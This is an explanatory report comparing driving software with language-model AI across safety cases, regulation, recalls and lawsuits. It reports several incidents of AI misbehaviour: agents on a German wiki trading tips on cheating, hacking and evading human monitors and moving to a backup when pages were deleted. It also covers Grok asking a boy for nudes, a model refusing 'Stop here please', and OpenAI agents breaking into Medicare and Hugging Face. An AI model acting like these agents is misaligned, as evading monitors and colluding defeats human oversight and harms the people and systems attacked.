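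The closest thing to resistance came from agents that had taken over a largely disused German programming wiki. Fortune (2026) reported that independent researchers found AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits there over roughly two months to exchange tips on cheating, hacking and avoiding human monitors. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent directed the others to a backup. The moderators could only delete pages, but OpenAI could have shut the agents down at any time if it had known what they were doing.

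### METR's judgement of the catastrophic risk

In March, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 and accepted that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the new rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about its models as of July. They based this mainly on the models' lack of ability to cause a catastrophe, and put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.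 After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as fairly lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages. It removed nothing, and they did not change their conclusions.

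Any rating of this kind has a wider problem. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model better behaved or only better at the benchmarks. She doubts that anyone can confidently limit the risk even for the next few months.

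A car's driving network also lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe of this sort, and will lack it however well it learns to drive, as long as its only outputs are steering and acceleration. An agent's limits are less durable because they depend on how capable current models are, and companies are working to remove them. METR looked at one sign of this in November, with much greater access to Anthropic's data, when it reviewed the part of the August report about AI that automates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold already.

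## Language models inside cars

A new Tesla has both kinds of AI. FSD drives while the driver watches the road, and Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, talks to anyone in the car. The two are still separate systems, but Tesla is working on letting Grok direct FSD. Researchers have gone further and built driving software from language models.

### FSD and Grok in the same car

| | FSD (Supervised) | Grok |
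|---|---|---|
| What it takes in | Camera images, position, motion and the planned route | Anything people in the car say |
| What it controls | Steering, acceleration and braking | Its own speech, the destination, phone calls, music, climate control and the glovebox |
| How it can fail | It runs a red light or loses sight of a car in glare | It invents a fact or says something unfit for a child |
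| Who is exposed | People in the car and on the road nearby | People in the car, and others on the road if it distracts the driver |

FSD runs on the car's own computer, while Grok needs an internet connection, and xAI processes what people say to it. According to Tesla's *Grok* page, conversations stay anonymous to Tesla and are not linked to the driver or the vehicle. This is good for privacy, but could make it hard to find out after a crash whether the driver had been absorbed in a conversation with Grok.

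Grok arrived in all new Teslas on 12 July 2025 (Mathews, *Elon Musk’s latest blending of business interests puts his Grok AI chatbot*, 2025). At first it could only talk. Tesla wrote in its release notes that Grok "does not issue commands to your car" (reproduced in Tesla Oracle, *Grok comes to Tesla vehicles in the 2025.26 software update*, 2025).

In December 2025 Tesla let Grok add and edit navigation destinations. A driver could ask for the best Thai restaurant nearby or a charger within walking distance of a coffee shop, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *2025.44.25.1 Release Notes*. FSD follows the navigation route, so a driver could now change where the car was heading by talking to a chatbot, although FSD still made every driving decision on the way.

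A spring 2026 update let drivers start a conversation by saying "Hey Grok". In July, Grok gained control of phone calls, music, climate control and the glovebox, Electrek reported, and Tesla announced that Grok would be available across Europe. If Grok misunderstands a request like these, the likely result is a cabin that is too cold or directions to the wrong restaurant.

Directing FSD by voice would be a bigger step. In June 2026, Musk said that in about three months owners would be able to talk to the car like a chauffeur, with requests such as "turn right here", according to TechDefused. Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, confirmed in July that his team was working on the feature. At the time, drivers who wanted FSD to take a different road at a junction sometimes had to hint at it by switching on the turn signal early, according to IT之家's *特斯拉正开发Grok语音控制FSD功能，未来可像与司机对话般指挥自动驾驶* (2026). Tesla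 does not appear to have launched the feature by early December.

### What Grok says to people in the car

In October 2025, the month Grok reached Canadian Teslas, Farah Nasser was driving with her 12-year-old son, her daughter and her daughter's friend. Daily Hive reported that both girls were 10. The children were chatting with Grok about whether Cristiano Ronaldo or Lionel Messi was the better footballer. Nasser, a former journalist from Toronto, told CBC News that Grok then asked her son, "Why don't you send me some nudes?"

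MobileSyrup's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI reportedly asked Toronto boy to send nudes* (2025) reports that the setting for adult content was off, but so was the children's mode. Nasser's son had picked a personality called Gork, which the menu described only as a "lazy male". AutoGuide's *Tesla’s Dashboard Grok AI Makes An Inappropriate Request To Kids* quotes Nasser as saying that a label such as "R-rated" would have stopped him from choosing it. The evidence for the exchange is Nasser's account. Tesla and xAI did not answer CBC's questions and sent what looked like an automatic reply: "Legacy media lies".

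This was a chatbot's failure, and it could have happened on a phone. But Grok came with a software update to the family car, without a parent having to install it as they would on a child's phone.

xAI also seems to have designed some of Grok's modes without drivers in mind. The reviewer in Carwow's *Tesla’s Grok is the best AI assistant I’ve ever used* tried "Meditation", which began by inviting them to close their eyes. They remarked that this was not ideal advice at 70 miles an hour on the A1, a British trunk road. "Motivation" suggested 20 press-ups. Either suggestion would be harmless at home, which supports Dobbe's argument that safety depends on the setting. In these modes Grok loses its access to the car's functions, but it can still tell the driver to do something dangerous.

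Ordinary conversation may be a bigger problem. In April 2026 CNBC rode around New York with Mike Nelson, a lawyer who owns a Model Y. Nelson called Grok his main entertainment on the road and asked it about gardening and historical trivia while FSD drove, according to a machine-written summary of the CNBC report in Elektrine's *We tried out xAI's Grok chatbot while driving a Tesla in NYC*. He admitted he had not been paying attention while crossing the busy George Washington Bridge. Digital Today, which also summarised the report, says CNBC found that such engaging conversations could affect driving safety.

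One driver's admission can't show how much Grok contributed, since people using driver assistance stop watching the road even without a conversation to distract them. But driver assistance and Grok could easily make each other's effect on attention worse, because FSD leaves the driver with little to do and talking to Grok is more interesting than watching traffic. Tesla's cabin camera may not detect that kind of distraction.

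Distracted driving killed 3,275 people in the United States in 2023, before Teslas had Grok, according to NHTSA figures in Fortune (2025). Talking to a chatbot is probably safer than typing to one, and Gizmodo points out that saying "Hey Grok" saves the driver from looking down at the screen. Researchers have explored whether a voice assistant could help tired drivers. A fair test of Grok's effect on drivers would randomly assign some to talk to Grok with FSD on and others to drive in silence, then measure how quickly each group reacted to a hazard. The Cybercab also carries Grok but has no driver to distract.

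### How one network can see, read and drive

While Grok and FSD remain separate, a false statement by Grok can't affect the steering. A vision-language-action model removes that separation because it is a single network that takes in camera images and words and produces driving commands, usually with some text as well.

Such a network converts both images and words into lists of numbers. Software cuts each camera image into small patches and turns each patch into a list, much as a language model does with each token of text. The network then processes patches and words together, so the word "cyclist" in an instruction can change how much weight the network gives to the part of the image that shows a cyclist. Developers usually start with a model already trained on images and text from the internet, then train it further on driving.

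SimLingo, a research system from 2025, works this way. It drives in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, using a camera but no radar or lidar. It also comments on what it is doing and follows instructions. Teaching it to follow instructions was difficult because in recordings of ordinary driving, the right action is usually clear from the picture alone, so a network can learn to ignore the words. SimLingo's developers therefore paired the same scene with several instructions, each with the path that would carry it out.

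The car's running commentary is meant to reassure passengers, but it may leave out what determined the car's actions, just as a chatbot's explanation may leave out what determined its answer.

### The safety case for SimLingo

Unlike today's robotaxis, SimLingo lets passengers tell it how to drive, so it has to recognise dangerous instructions. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a passenger who tells the car to reverse when pedestrians or other vehicles are behind it.

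Their paper describes how to build a safety case for such a system. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument starts with a broad claim, such as "SimLingo is sufficiently safe in the CARLA simulator", and breaks it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for a test result to support it.

To find those smaller claims, Yu and colleagues used hazard analysis and risk assessment, a standard method in the car industry. They listed five functions SimLingo must perform, including interpreting the camera images, reaching its destination and rejecting dangerous instructions. They also listed nine driving situations, such as crossing a junction, changing lanes, overtaking and reversing. For each situation, they asked what would happen if one of the functions failed, how bad that would be, how likely it was and whether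 anyone could still control the car.

The standard method covers only hazards. Yu and colleagues added safe instructions, because a car that rejected every instruction would never obey a dangerous one but would also be useless. Their safety case therefore needs evidence that, in each situation, the car rejects dangerous instructions and accepts safe ones. Whether an instruction is safe can depend on the scene. "Overtake" is reasonable on a clear, straight road but could be fatal just before a bend, so testers have to label each instruction together with its scene.

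The plan is useful for gathering evidence, but it doesn't measure how often SimLingo obeys a dangerous instruction, and the claims apply only to a simulator. Yu and colleagues leave for later work ambiguous requests and requests worded to deceive the system, which have caused chatbot developers the most trouble.

### A test of spoken commands

Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, look at how a carmaker might use a language model that another company built. They distinguish four uses:

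- supporting tasks that don't affect safety, such as voice control of the entertainment system
- helping engineers list hazards before a car goes on the road
- explaining the car's decisions while it drives
- planning or controlling the driving itself

Grok's current powers are mostly in the first group, and directing FSD by voice would move it into the last.

Feakins and colleagues, one of whom works at Jaguar Land Rover, focus on how much control a carmaker has over the model. A carmaker normally oversees a driving model from the first data collection to the final test. If it buys a general-purpose model, it controls neither the data nor the training, and many of the available safeguards amount to plain-language instructions to the model. The main industry document on AI safety in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, has only a few short sections on making a model's behaviour match what people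 intend.

To see what could go wrong, the researchers tested Talk2Drive, an open-source program that turns speech into driving commands. Speech-recognition software transcribes what the driver says, a language model chooses a command, and Talk2Drive sends it to the vehicle. For each of four language models, the researchers spoke 30 commands into a laptop, ten each for highways, junctions and parking.

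Speed was the clearest problem. GPT-5.2 took 3.1 seconds on average from speech to command. In that time a car at 30 miles an hour travels about 136 feet, so a passenger who said "turn right here" could be well past the turning. Claude Opus 4.5 took 3.7 seconds, and the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo took 1.8. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which reasons before it answers, once took 105 seconds, long enough for the car to travel most of a mile. Feakins and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are unsuitable for this job, though extra reasoning helps chatbots with hard problems.

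Some of the responses were also wrong. When a researcher said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist, while the three newer models all chose to stop. Refusing is usually cautious for a chatbot, but it may be dangerous in a moving car. In another case, the researcher asked the car to slow down and move to the right lane, but the transcription came out blank and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to change lanes to the left.

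The test can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers spoke each command anew each time and the models did not all receive the same text. Claude did not cause the blank transcription, but it was wrong to act on it. The models agreed with Talk2Drive's simple keyword rules on 57 to 70 per cent of commands, but those rules turn "Please speed up" into a lane change, so disagreement may be a good sign. Feakins and colleagues say they aimed to show that such failures exist, not to measure how often they happen.

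Even so, they regard the slowest responses, the refusals and the transcription errors as "decisive barriers to safe deployment" in safety-critical driving. When they drafted a safety case for a car steered this way, they had to mark several parts incomplete because no adequate evidence existed. They acknowledge that smaller or more efficient models might do better. Delay matters less for some requests. If a passenger asks the car to park away from other vehicles, FSD could keep driving normally while the language model interpreted the request.

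### Whether broad knowledge makes a car safer

The main argument for putting general-purpose models in cars is that cars encounter situations no one has recorded. For example, a farmer might prop up a board with "BRIDGE OUT" painted on it. Software trained only on driving may never have encountered such a board, but a model trained on much of the internet would be able to interpret the words and recognize the danger of driving on. Broader knowledge might also have helped the Waymo that tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic.

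Ullrich and colleagues, in their survey of automated-vehicle safety, reject the idea that narrow AI is the only workable choice. They think general AI could handle rare situations (corner cases) better at higher levels of automation, but they don't test this view. Yu and colleagues report that vision-language-action systems perform well on the public leaderboard for CARLA, a driving simulator. But a simulator contains only the situations its designers thought of, so it is a poor test of how these systems handle surprises.

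The argument against using language models in cars is that their knowledge comes with a chatbot's faults. Feakins and colleagues mention hallucination, prompt injection and flattery. In a car, the model might hallucinate a pedestrian. Prompt injection could be a roadside sign worded to mislead the software, and a flattering model might accept an impatient passenger's claim that the junction is clear. They also point out that language models are not designed to follow a continuous situation. A chatbot can answer two similar questions differently without much harm, but if a car decides to pass a cyclist and reverses that decision half a second later, it may hit the cyclist.

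A carmaker can't rely on the language model developer's tests to rule these faults out either, because further training on driving would invalidate them.

The two sides disagree about quantities that nobody has measured. If ordinary driving software fails in an unusual scene once every 100,000 miles, and broad knowledge would prevent half of those failures, a general model would prevent one failure every 200,000 miles. It would make the car safer only if it introduced new failures of similar severity less often than that. Developers could measure this by building two versions of the same driving software, one from a general model, and comparing them on both ordinary and unusual roads. Testing on ordinary roads is important because the new failures could happen on any mile.

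### A general model that only drives

A general-purpose model in a car doesn't have to behave like a chatbot. Waymo's researchers built an experimental driving model called EMMA on Google's Gemini in 2024. If a company let a model like that produce only a path for the car and gave passengers no way to talk to it, nobody could use it to write a scam email, even though it would still contain a great deal of knowledge unrelated to driving. It could do harm only through the car's movements, but its mistakes might be harder to predict than those of other driving software.

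Tesla's newest software shows that a driving model can gain new outputs without taking open-ended requests. FSD V15, which began reaching early-access users on 21 November 2026, uses one large model both to produce driving commands and to generate a realistic video of the car's surroundings for the screen, according to 爱范儿's *把“GTA”搬进汽车！特斯拉推送FSD v15* (2026). Cummings's 2025 remark that self-driving cars contained no generative AI is therefore out of date. The video doesn't steer the car, but generated video can look convincing and still leave something out, which would matter to a driver who watched the screen instead of the road. Tesla says V15 has cut critical interventions by drivers 25-fold, but Nedelea notes in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that the company doesn't say what it is comparing V15 with.

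V15 also lets the driver tap a spot on that picture to send the car there. A tap can only specify a place, so engineers know what kinds of request to test. A passenger speaking to the car could ask for anything, such as following the taxi in front, hurrying because someone is bleeding, or stopping "by the man in the hat". The car would have to interpret each request and determine whether it was safe at that moment. In a robotaxi, those requests would come from strangers, some of whom would try to trick the car for fun.

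How much of this risk Grok brings to FSD will depend on how Tesla connects them. If Grok can only send commands from a fixed list, such as turning, stopping and parking, and FSD blocks any it classifies as unsafe, engineers can test every command in a wide range of traffic. If passengers' words go straight into the driving network, Tesla will have as many possible requests to test as a chatbot developer has.

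## What regulators and courts can do

NHTSA can make a carmaker fix every car that has a dangerous defect. No American agency has the same power over chatbots. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't fix or withdraw their copies. Laws on chatbots mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Courts can make either kind of company pay for harm, though often years later.

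### From a crash report to a recall

A US defect case usually starts with complaints from drivers, crash reports from carmakers or warranty claims. NHTSA's staff look for patterns in them and consider how often the fault occurs and how badly it could hurt people, according to the agency's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*. One complaint about a car braking for a shadow probably won't prompt an investigation, but several hundred may.

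Most investigations start with a preliminary evaluation. NHTSA sends the manufacturer a list of questions, studies the answers, and then closes the case, gets a recall or moves on to an engineering analysis. The engineering analysis involves harder questions and often NHTSA's own tests. An undated NHTSA presentation gives targets of four months for the preliminary evaluation and 12 for the engineering analysis.

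The Autopilot case took much longer. NHTSA opened it in August 2021 because Teslas using Autopilot kept hitting parked emergency vehicles, many of them surrounded by cones, illuminated arrows or flares. The agency upgraded the case in June 2022, and Tesla filed a recall in December 2023, according to *Tesla Autopilot Safety Recall Investigated*. The process took 28 months from opening to recall, compared with a combined target of 16. NHTSA's two investigations of FSD are still going through the same stages.

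A recall rarely takes cars off the road. The manufacturer tells NHTSA and the owners about the defect and repairs it for free. The law requires manufacturers to notify NHTSA of any safety defect that creates an unreasonable risk, even if the agency hasn't asked about it. *Part I Navigating NHTSA*, a guide from the law firm Honigman, says the vast majority of recent recalls began with little or no involvement from the agency. If a company refuses to recall its cars, NHTSA can order a recall and enforce the order in court, but companies usually give in before that.

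### Two million updated Teslas

Tesla's recall covered 2,031,220 vehicles, across every model it had equipped with any version of Autopilot. Tesla sent the repair over the internet, so owners didn't have to visit a garage. By its first quarterly report, in May 2024, Tesla had recorded 1,821,966 vehicles as repaired, or 90 per cent. By January 2026 the figure was 2,007,492, or 98.8 per cent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

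The update was installed in 98.8 per cent of the cars, a completion rate few recalls of physical parts reach. But that rate doesn't measure how many crashes the update prevents. If the update prevented one crash in ten, about 90 per cent of the crashes would still happen.

The update made five changes, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists:

- closer monitoring of the driver just after Autopilot comes on
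- stricter demands for attention near traffic lights and stop signs off the highway
- a one-week suspension of Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings
- larger warnings, placed higher on the screen in the Model 3 and Model Y
- an option to start Autopilot with one pull of the stalk instead of two

With the single-pull option on, a driver who accidentally cancels the automatic steering also cancels the cruise control, so the car slows down noticeably. Tesla left the option off in cars already on the road. Owners had to find it in a menu to turn it on, and could turn it off again, even while driving. A car could therefore count as remedied without this protection.

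On 25 April 2024 NHTSA opened a follow-up inquiry into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes, with no recorded injuries, in cars that already had the update. In nine of them the Tesla hit something in its path, in six it lost its grip on the road, and in five the driver had accidentally turned off the automatic steering. NHTSA had found the same three types of crash before the recall.

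NHTSA also tested the warnings on its own track. With the cabin camera covered, its testers found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. That is worrying for drivers whose cars have no cabin camera, or whose camera can't see them, but it doesn't show how the update worked when the camera had a clear view of the driver.

Twenty crashes don't prove that the recall failed, because there might have been 40 without it. To find out whether the recall worked, NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with Autopilot on, both for cars with the update and for cars without it. It also asked why Tesla had made two changes outside the recall, one to reduce skidding on wet roads and one to reduce high-speed collisions in turn lanes. If those changes fixed safety defects, Tesla should have reported them as recalls. NHTSA does not appear to have published its conclusions.

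### Tesla's request for exemptions in Europe

American carmakers certify their own cars, and NHTSA checks afterwards. In the EU, a national authority has to approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, as the Dutch authority RDW explains. Tesla therefore had to persuade European regulators that FSD was safe before customers there could use it.

FSD did not fit UN Regulation 171, the driver-assistance rules that the EU applies. Tesla instead sought approval under Article 39 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), which allows exemptions for new technology. The manufacturer must explain why the technology conflicts with the rules and present test results proving that it is at least as safe as the rules require. Ford had already used Article 39 to get approval for a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways.

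Tesla said FSD was incompatible with "traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations" because a neural network had learned to drive from people. It asked that FSD be allowed to start manoeuvres without requiring the driver's hands on the wheel, on and off highways, and to start them even during an attention warning. It also wanted FSD to be allowed to corner harder than the rules permit and to exceed the speed limit when surrounding traffic did.

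For example, in older driving software, an engineer can find the line of code that sets the maximum sideways acceleration when cornering. A network has no such line, so testers have to measure how hard the car corners in practice. Tesla found that FSD reached 3 metres per second squared of sideways acceleration 55 to 75 per cent less often than people driving Teslas themselves. Tesla argued that a fixed limit could stop the network from doing something sensible it had learned from good drivers.

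This is a fair argument against some rules but not all, because engineers can check a learned system's output with ordinary software and block anything above a limit. Tesla has since accepted a fixed limit on speed. Drivers could previously let the car exceed the posted limit by up to 50 per cent, and now they can allow at most 10 per cent. On a road with a limit of 50 kilometres an hour, that lowers the car's maximum speed from 75 to 55.

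Speed had been one of the main objections. Tesla had examined 708 randomly chosen European cases in which FSD was above the speed limit it had detected. In 98 per cent of the high-speed cases, it was going no faster than the median car nearby, but the nearby cars may also have been driving dangerously fast. The European Transport Safety Council's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) called on the EU to reject two of the system's speed functions.

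The Netherlands approved FSD on 10 April 2026, according to The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla's FSD Supervised* (2026). The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, says in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* that it checked how Tesla had gathered its data and made more than 1,000 test runs of its own. By mid-June, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres (15 million miles) with no "relevant incidents", a term RDW doesn't define. That distance is far too short to measure a death rate. RDW has made Tesla report on safety every month instead of every year, and it can require changes if it finds a problem.

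Almost a dozen other countries have approved the system, and EU member states are due to vote on 15 December 2026 on whether to approve it across the EU. According to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026), approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. France had been one of the strongest critics, but on 4 December its transport minister said it would vote in favour. By then Tesla had tightened its driver monitoring and renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving.

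If the EU refuses, Tesla's existing national approvals would end six months later under Article 39 as the EU adopted it. Cars built before then could still enter service in countries that had accepted those approvals, so a refusal might not affect every Tesla that already has the software.

### A car without a brake pedal

American self-certification works well enough when a standard describes something every car has. The Cybercab, however, has no brake pedal, and one federal standard requires a foot control for the driver to apply the brakes. Tesla certified that the car met every applicable standard. NHTSA opened an audit on 3 September 2026, the day the service started, to find out how much that certification relied on Tesla deciding that some standards did not apply.

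Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox also has a vehicle without a steering wheel, but it asked NHTSA for an exemption and got one in July for a limited commercial service. Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, points out that Tesla followed the usual process, since carmakers normally certify their own compliance. The dispute is over whether a company can self-certify a car that lacks equipment the standards describe.

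NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests for information, which it had to answer under oath. They covered the brakes, the mirrors, turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns back, and whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls to certify the car. According to Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, Tesla answered by the extended deadline of 30 October, but the public version contains a single sentence saying the whole file is confidential, so passengers can't read the full reply that NHTSA received.

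NHTSA is rewriting some of these standards and has proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that only drive themselves. Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) reports that the agency has started work on eight sets of changes but says the existing standards will apply until it finishes. In its audit, NHTSA could find that Tesla broke the law without finding that the missing pedal makes the car dangerous, or clear Tesla without establishing how well the software drives.

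### What the law requires of chatbot developers

The EU's AI Act covers both kinds of AI, but it leaves the safety of driving software mainly to the vehicle approval rules. Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document how their models work, give information to businesses that build on them, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

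Developers of the most capable models have further duties. The AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, protect it from theft, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. Companies that had a model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026, the European Commission can enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

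US states have acted first. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe three laws on frontier AI (the most capable models).

| Law | In force from | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days |
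| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Duties similar to New York's, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

New York's law applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and its maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. The audits in Illinois may have more effect, because an outsider will check whether a developer has followed its own safety framework.

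Reporting duties also depend on what counts as an incident. California's definition mostly covers events that involve death, injury or a risk of catastrophe. The OpenAI agent that hacked into Australia's Medicare portal did little direct harm, so a similar breach in California might not qualify. NHTSA's rules have a lower threshold, and carmakers have reported hundreds of crashes under them, enough for the agency to look for patterns.

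California also has a law on companion chatbots, SB 243, which took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, and it lets people harmed by a violation sue.

Congress has not passed a comparable law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals that members had put forward by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they would require:

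- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make companies get approval before releasing an advanced model, much as European carmakers do.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that affect third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

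Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced systems, according to Reason.

### Who can take a model off the market

The AI Act gives the European Commission the clearest power to make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and lets it fine a developer that refuses. None of the three American state laws appears to give an agency that power. The federal bills would create a similar power if Congress passed one of them.

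Regulators can sometimes get a similar result through other laws. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about a month while it made changes. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using face recognition that wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid agreed to stop using the technology for security for five years and to delete algorithms it had built from customers' photographs. Because Rite Aid settled, no court decided whether the accusations were true.

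A developer can withdraw a model quickly if it runs the model on its own computers. OpenAI took about a day to replace the version of GPT-4o that flattered people, and did so without a request from a regulator. But a developer can't withdraw weights that users have already downloaded. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model offline, copy it, or remove its safeguards with further training.

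In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its language model LLaMA, and within about a week someone had posted them online. Meta asked websites to remove them, but people who had already downloaded them kept their copies. A regulator could order a developer to stop distributing a model and order websites to take it down, but those orders would not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

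Tesla has a record of every car it has built, so it could tell NHTSA that 23,728 cars had not yet received the Autopilot update, and it can keep trying to reach them. Nobody has a list of everyone who holds a copy of a downloaded model. Because there may be no effective remedy after an open model is released, checks before release matter more for open models than for cars.

### Tesla in court

NHTSA can make Tesla change its cars, but compensation for the people they injure is up to the courts. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to pick it up. The car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

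In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for a bystander's death in a Model S crash. It awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Electrek. The jury put more of the blame on the driver, but his inattention did not excuse Tesla. An appeals court could still overturn the verdict.

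In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to cancel the verdict or reduce the punitive damages. They argued that excessive awards discourage useful innovation and that Florida law limits punitive damages to three times the compensation. Their reading of the law would limit punitive damages to about $129 million and reduce the total award from $243 million to about $172 million. A state senator's bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems stalled in committee in March.

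Tesla has also faced cases over how it describes its software. In December 2025 a California judge ruled that the company had marketed Autopilot deceptively, a decision Senator Markey's office cites in its letter to NHTSA. The judge heard the case for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles and recommended suspending Tesla's licences for 30 days, but the department first gave the company time to change its marketing. Electrek's *Tesla now calls FSD Tesla Assisted Driving in China* (2026) says California seemed satisfied after Tesla added "(Supervised)" to the name and sold the feature only by subscription.

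Groups of buyers are suing Tesla, alleging that it made false promises about what its cars could do. A lower court allowed them to sue as classes, which lets one case cover many buyers but doesn't mean their claims are true. According to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*, Tesla has asked an appeals court to reverse that decision, arguing that nothing shows every buyer saw the disputed statement.

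### Chatbot makers in court

Courts have long treated cars as products whose makers can be liable for defects. The law is less settled on whether a chatbot is a product, and *Garcia v. Character Technologies* was one of the first cases to test that question. Megan Garcia sued the maker of the companion app Character.AI in October 2024, eight months after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship, and that the company had designed the app without adequate protection for children.

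The company argued that the US Constitution protects its chatbot's words as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared to accept that argument at such an early stage of the case. She let Garcia pursue claims that the app's design was defective, but not defect claims based on the ideas it expressed. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to Setzer's death.

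A jury might have found it harder to decide whether a chatbot caused a suicide than to decide what caused the Florida crash. The car's own data could show its speed, whether Autopilot was on and when the driver braked. A chatbot company may have every word of a conversation, but the transcript can't show what the user would have done without that conversation. A suicide also usually has several causes, and a company can point to the others.

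California's suit against OpenAI is about AI agents, so it may raise fewer questions about a user's state of mind. The state sued on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face. It alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Investigators have established much about what the agents did, but they have not established that OpenAI broke the law, and no court has ruled on that.

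OpenAI ran the agents itself, so it can't blame a customer the way Tesla could blame McGee. Much of the argument may be about what the company should have expected from models it was testing for their ability to hack. The case could take years. The Florida jury gave its verdict more than six years after the crash, and by then Tesla had released many newer versions of Autopilot.
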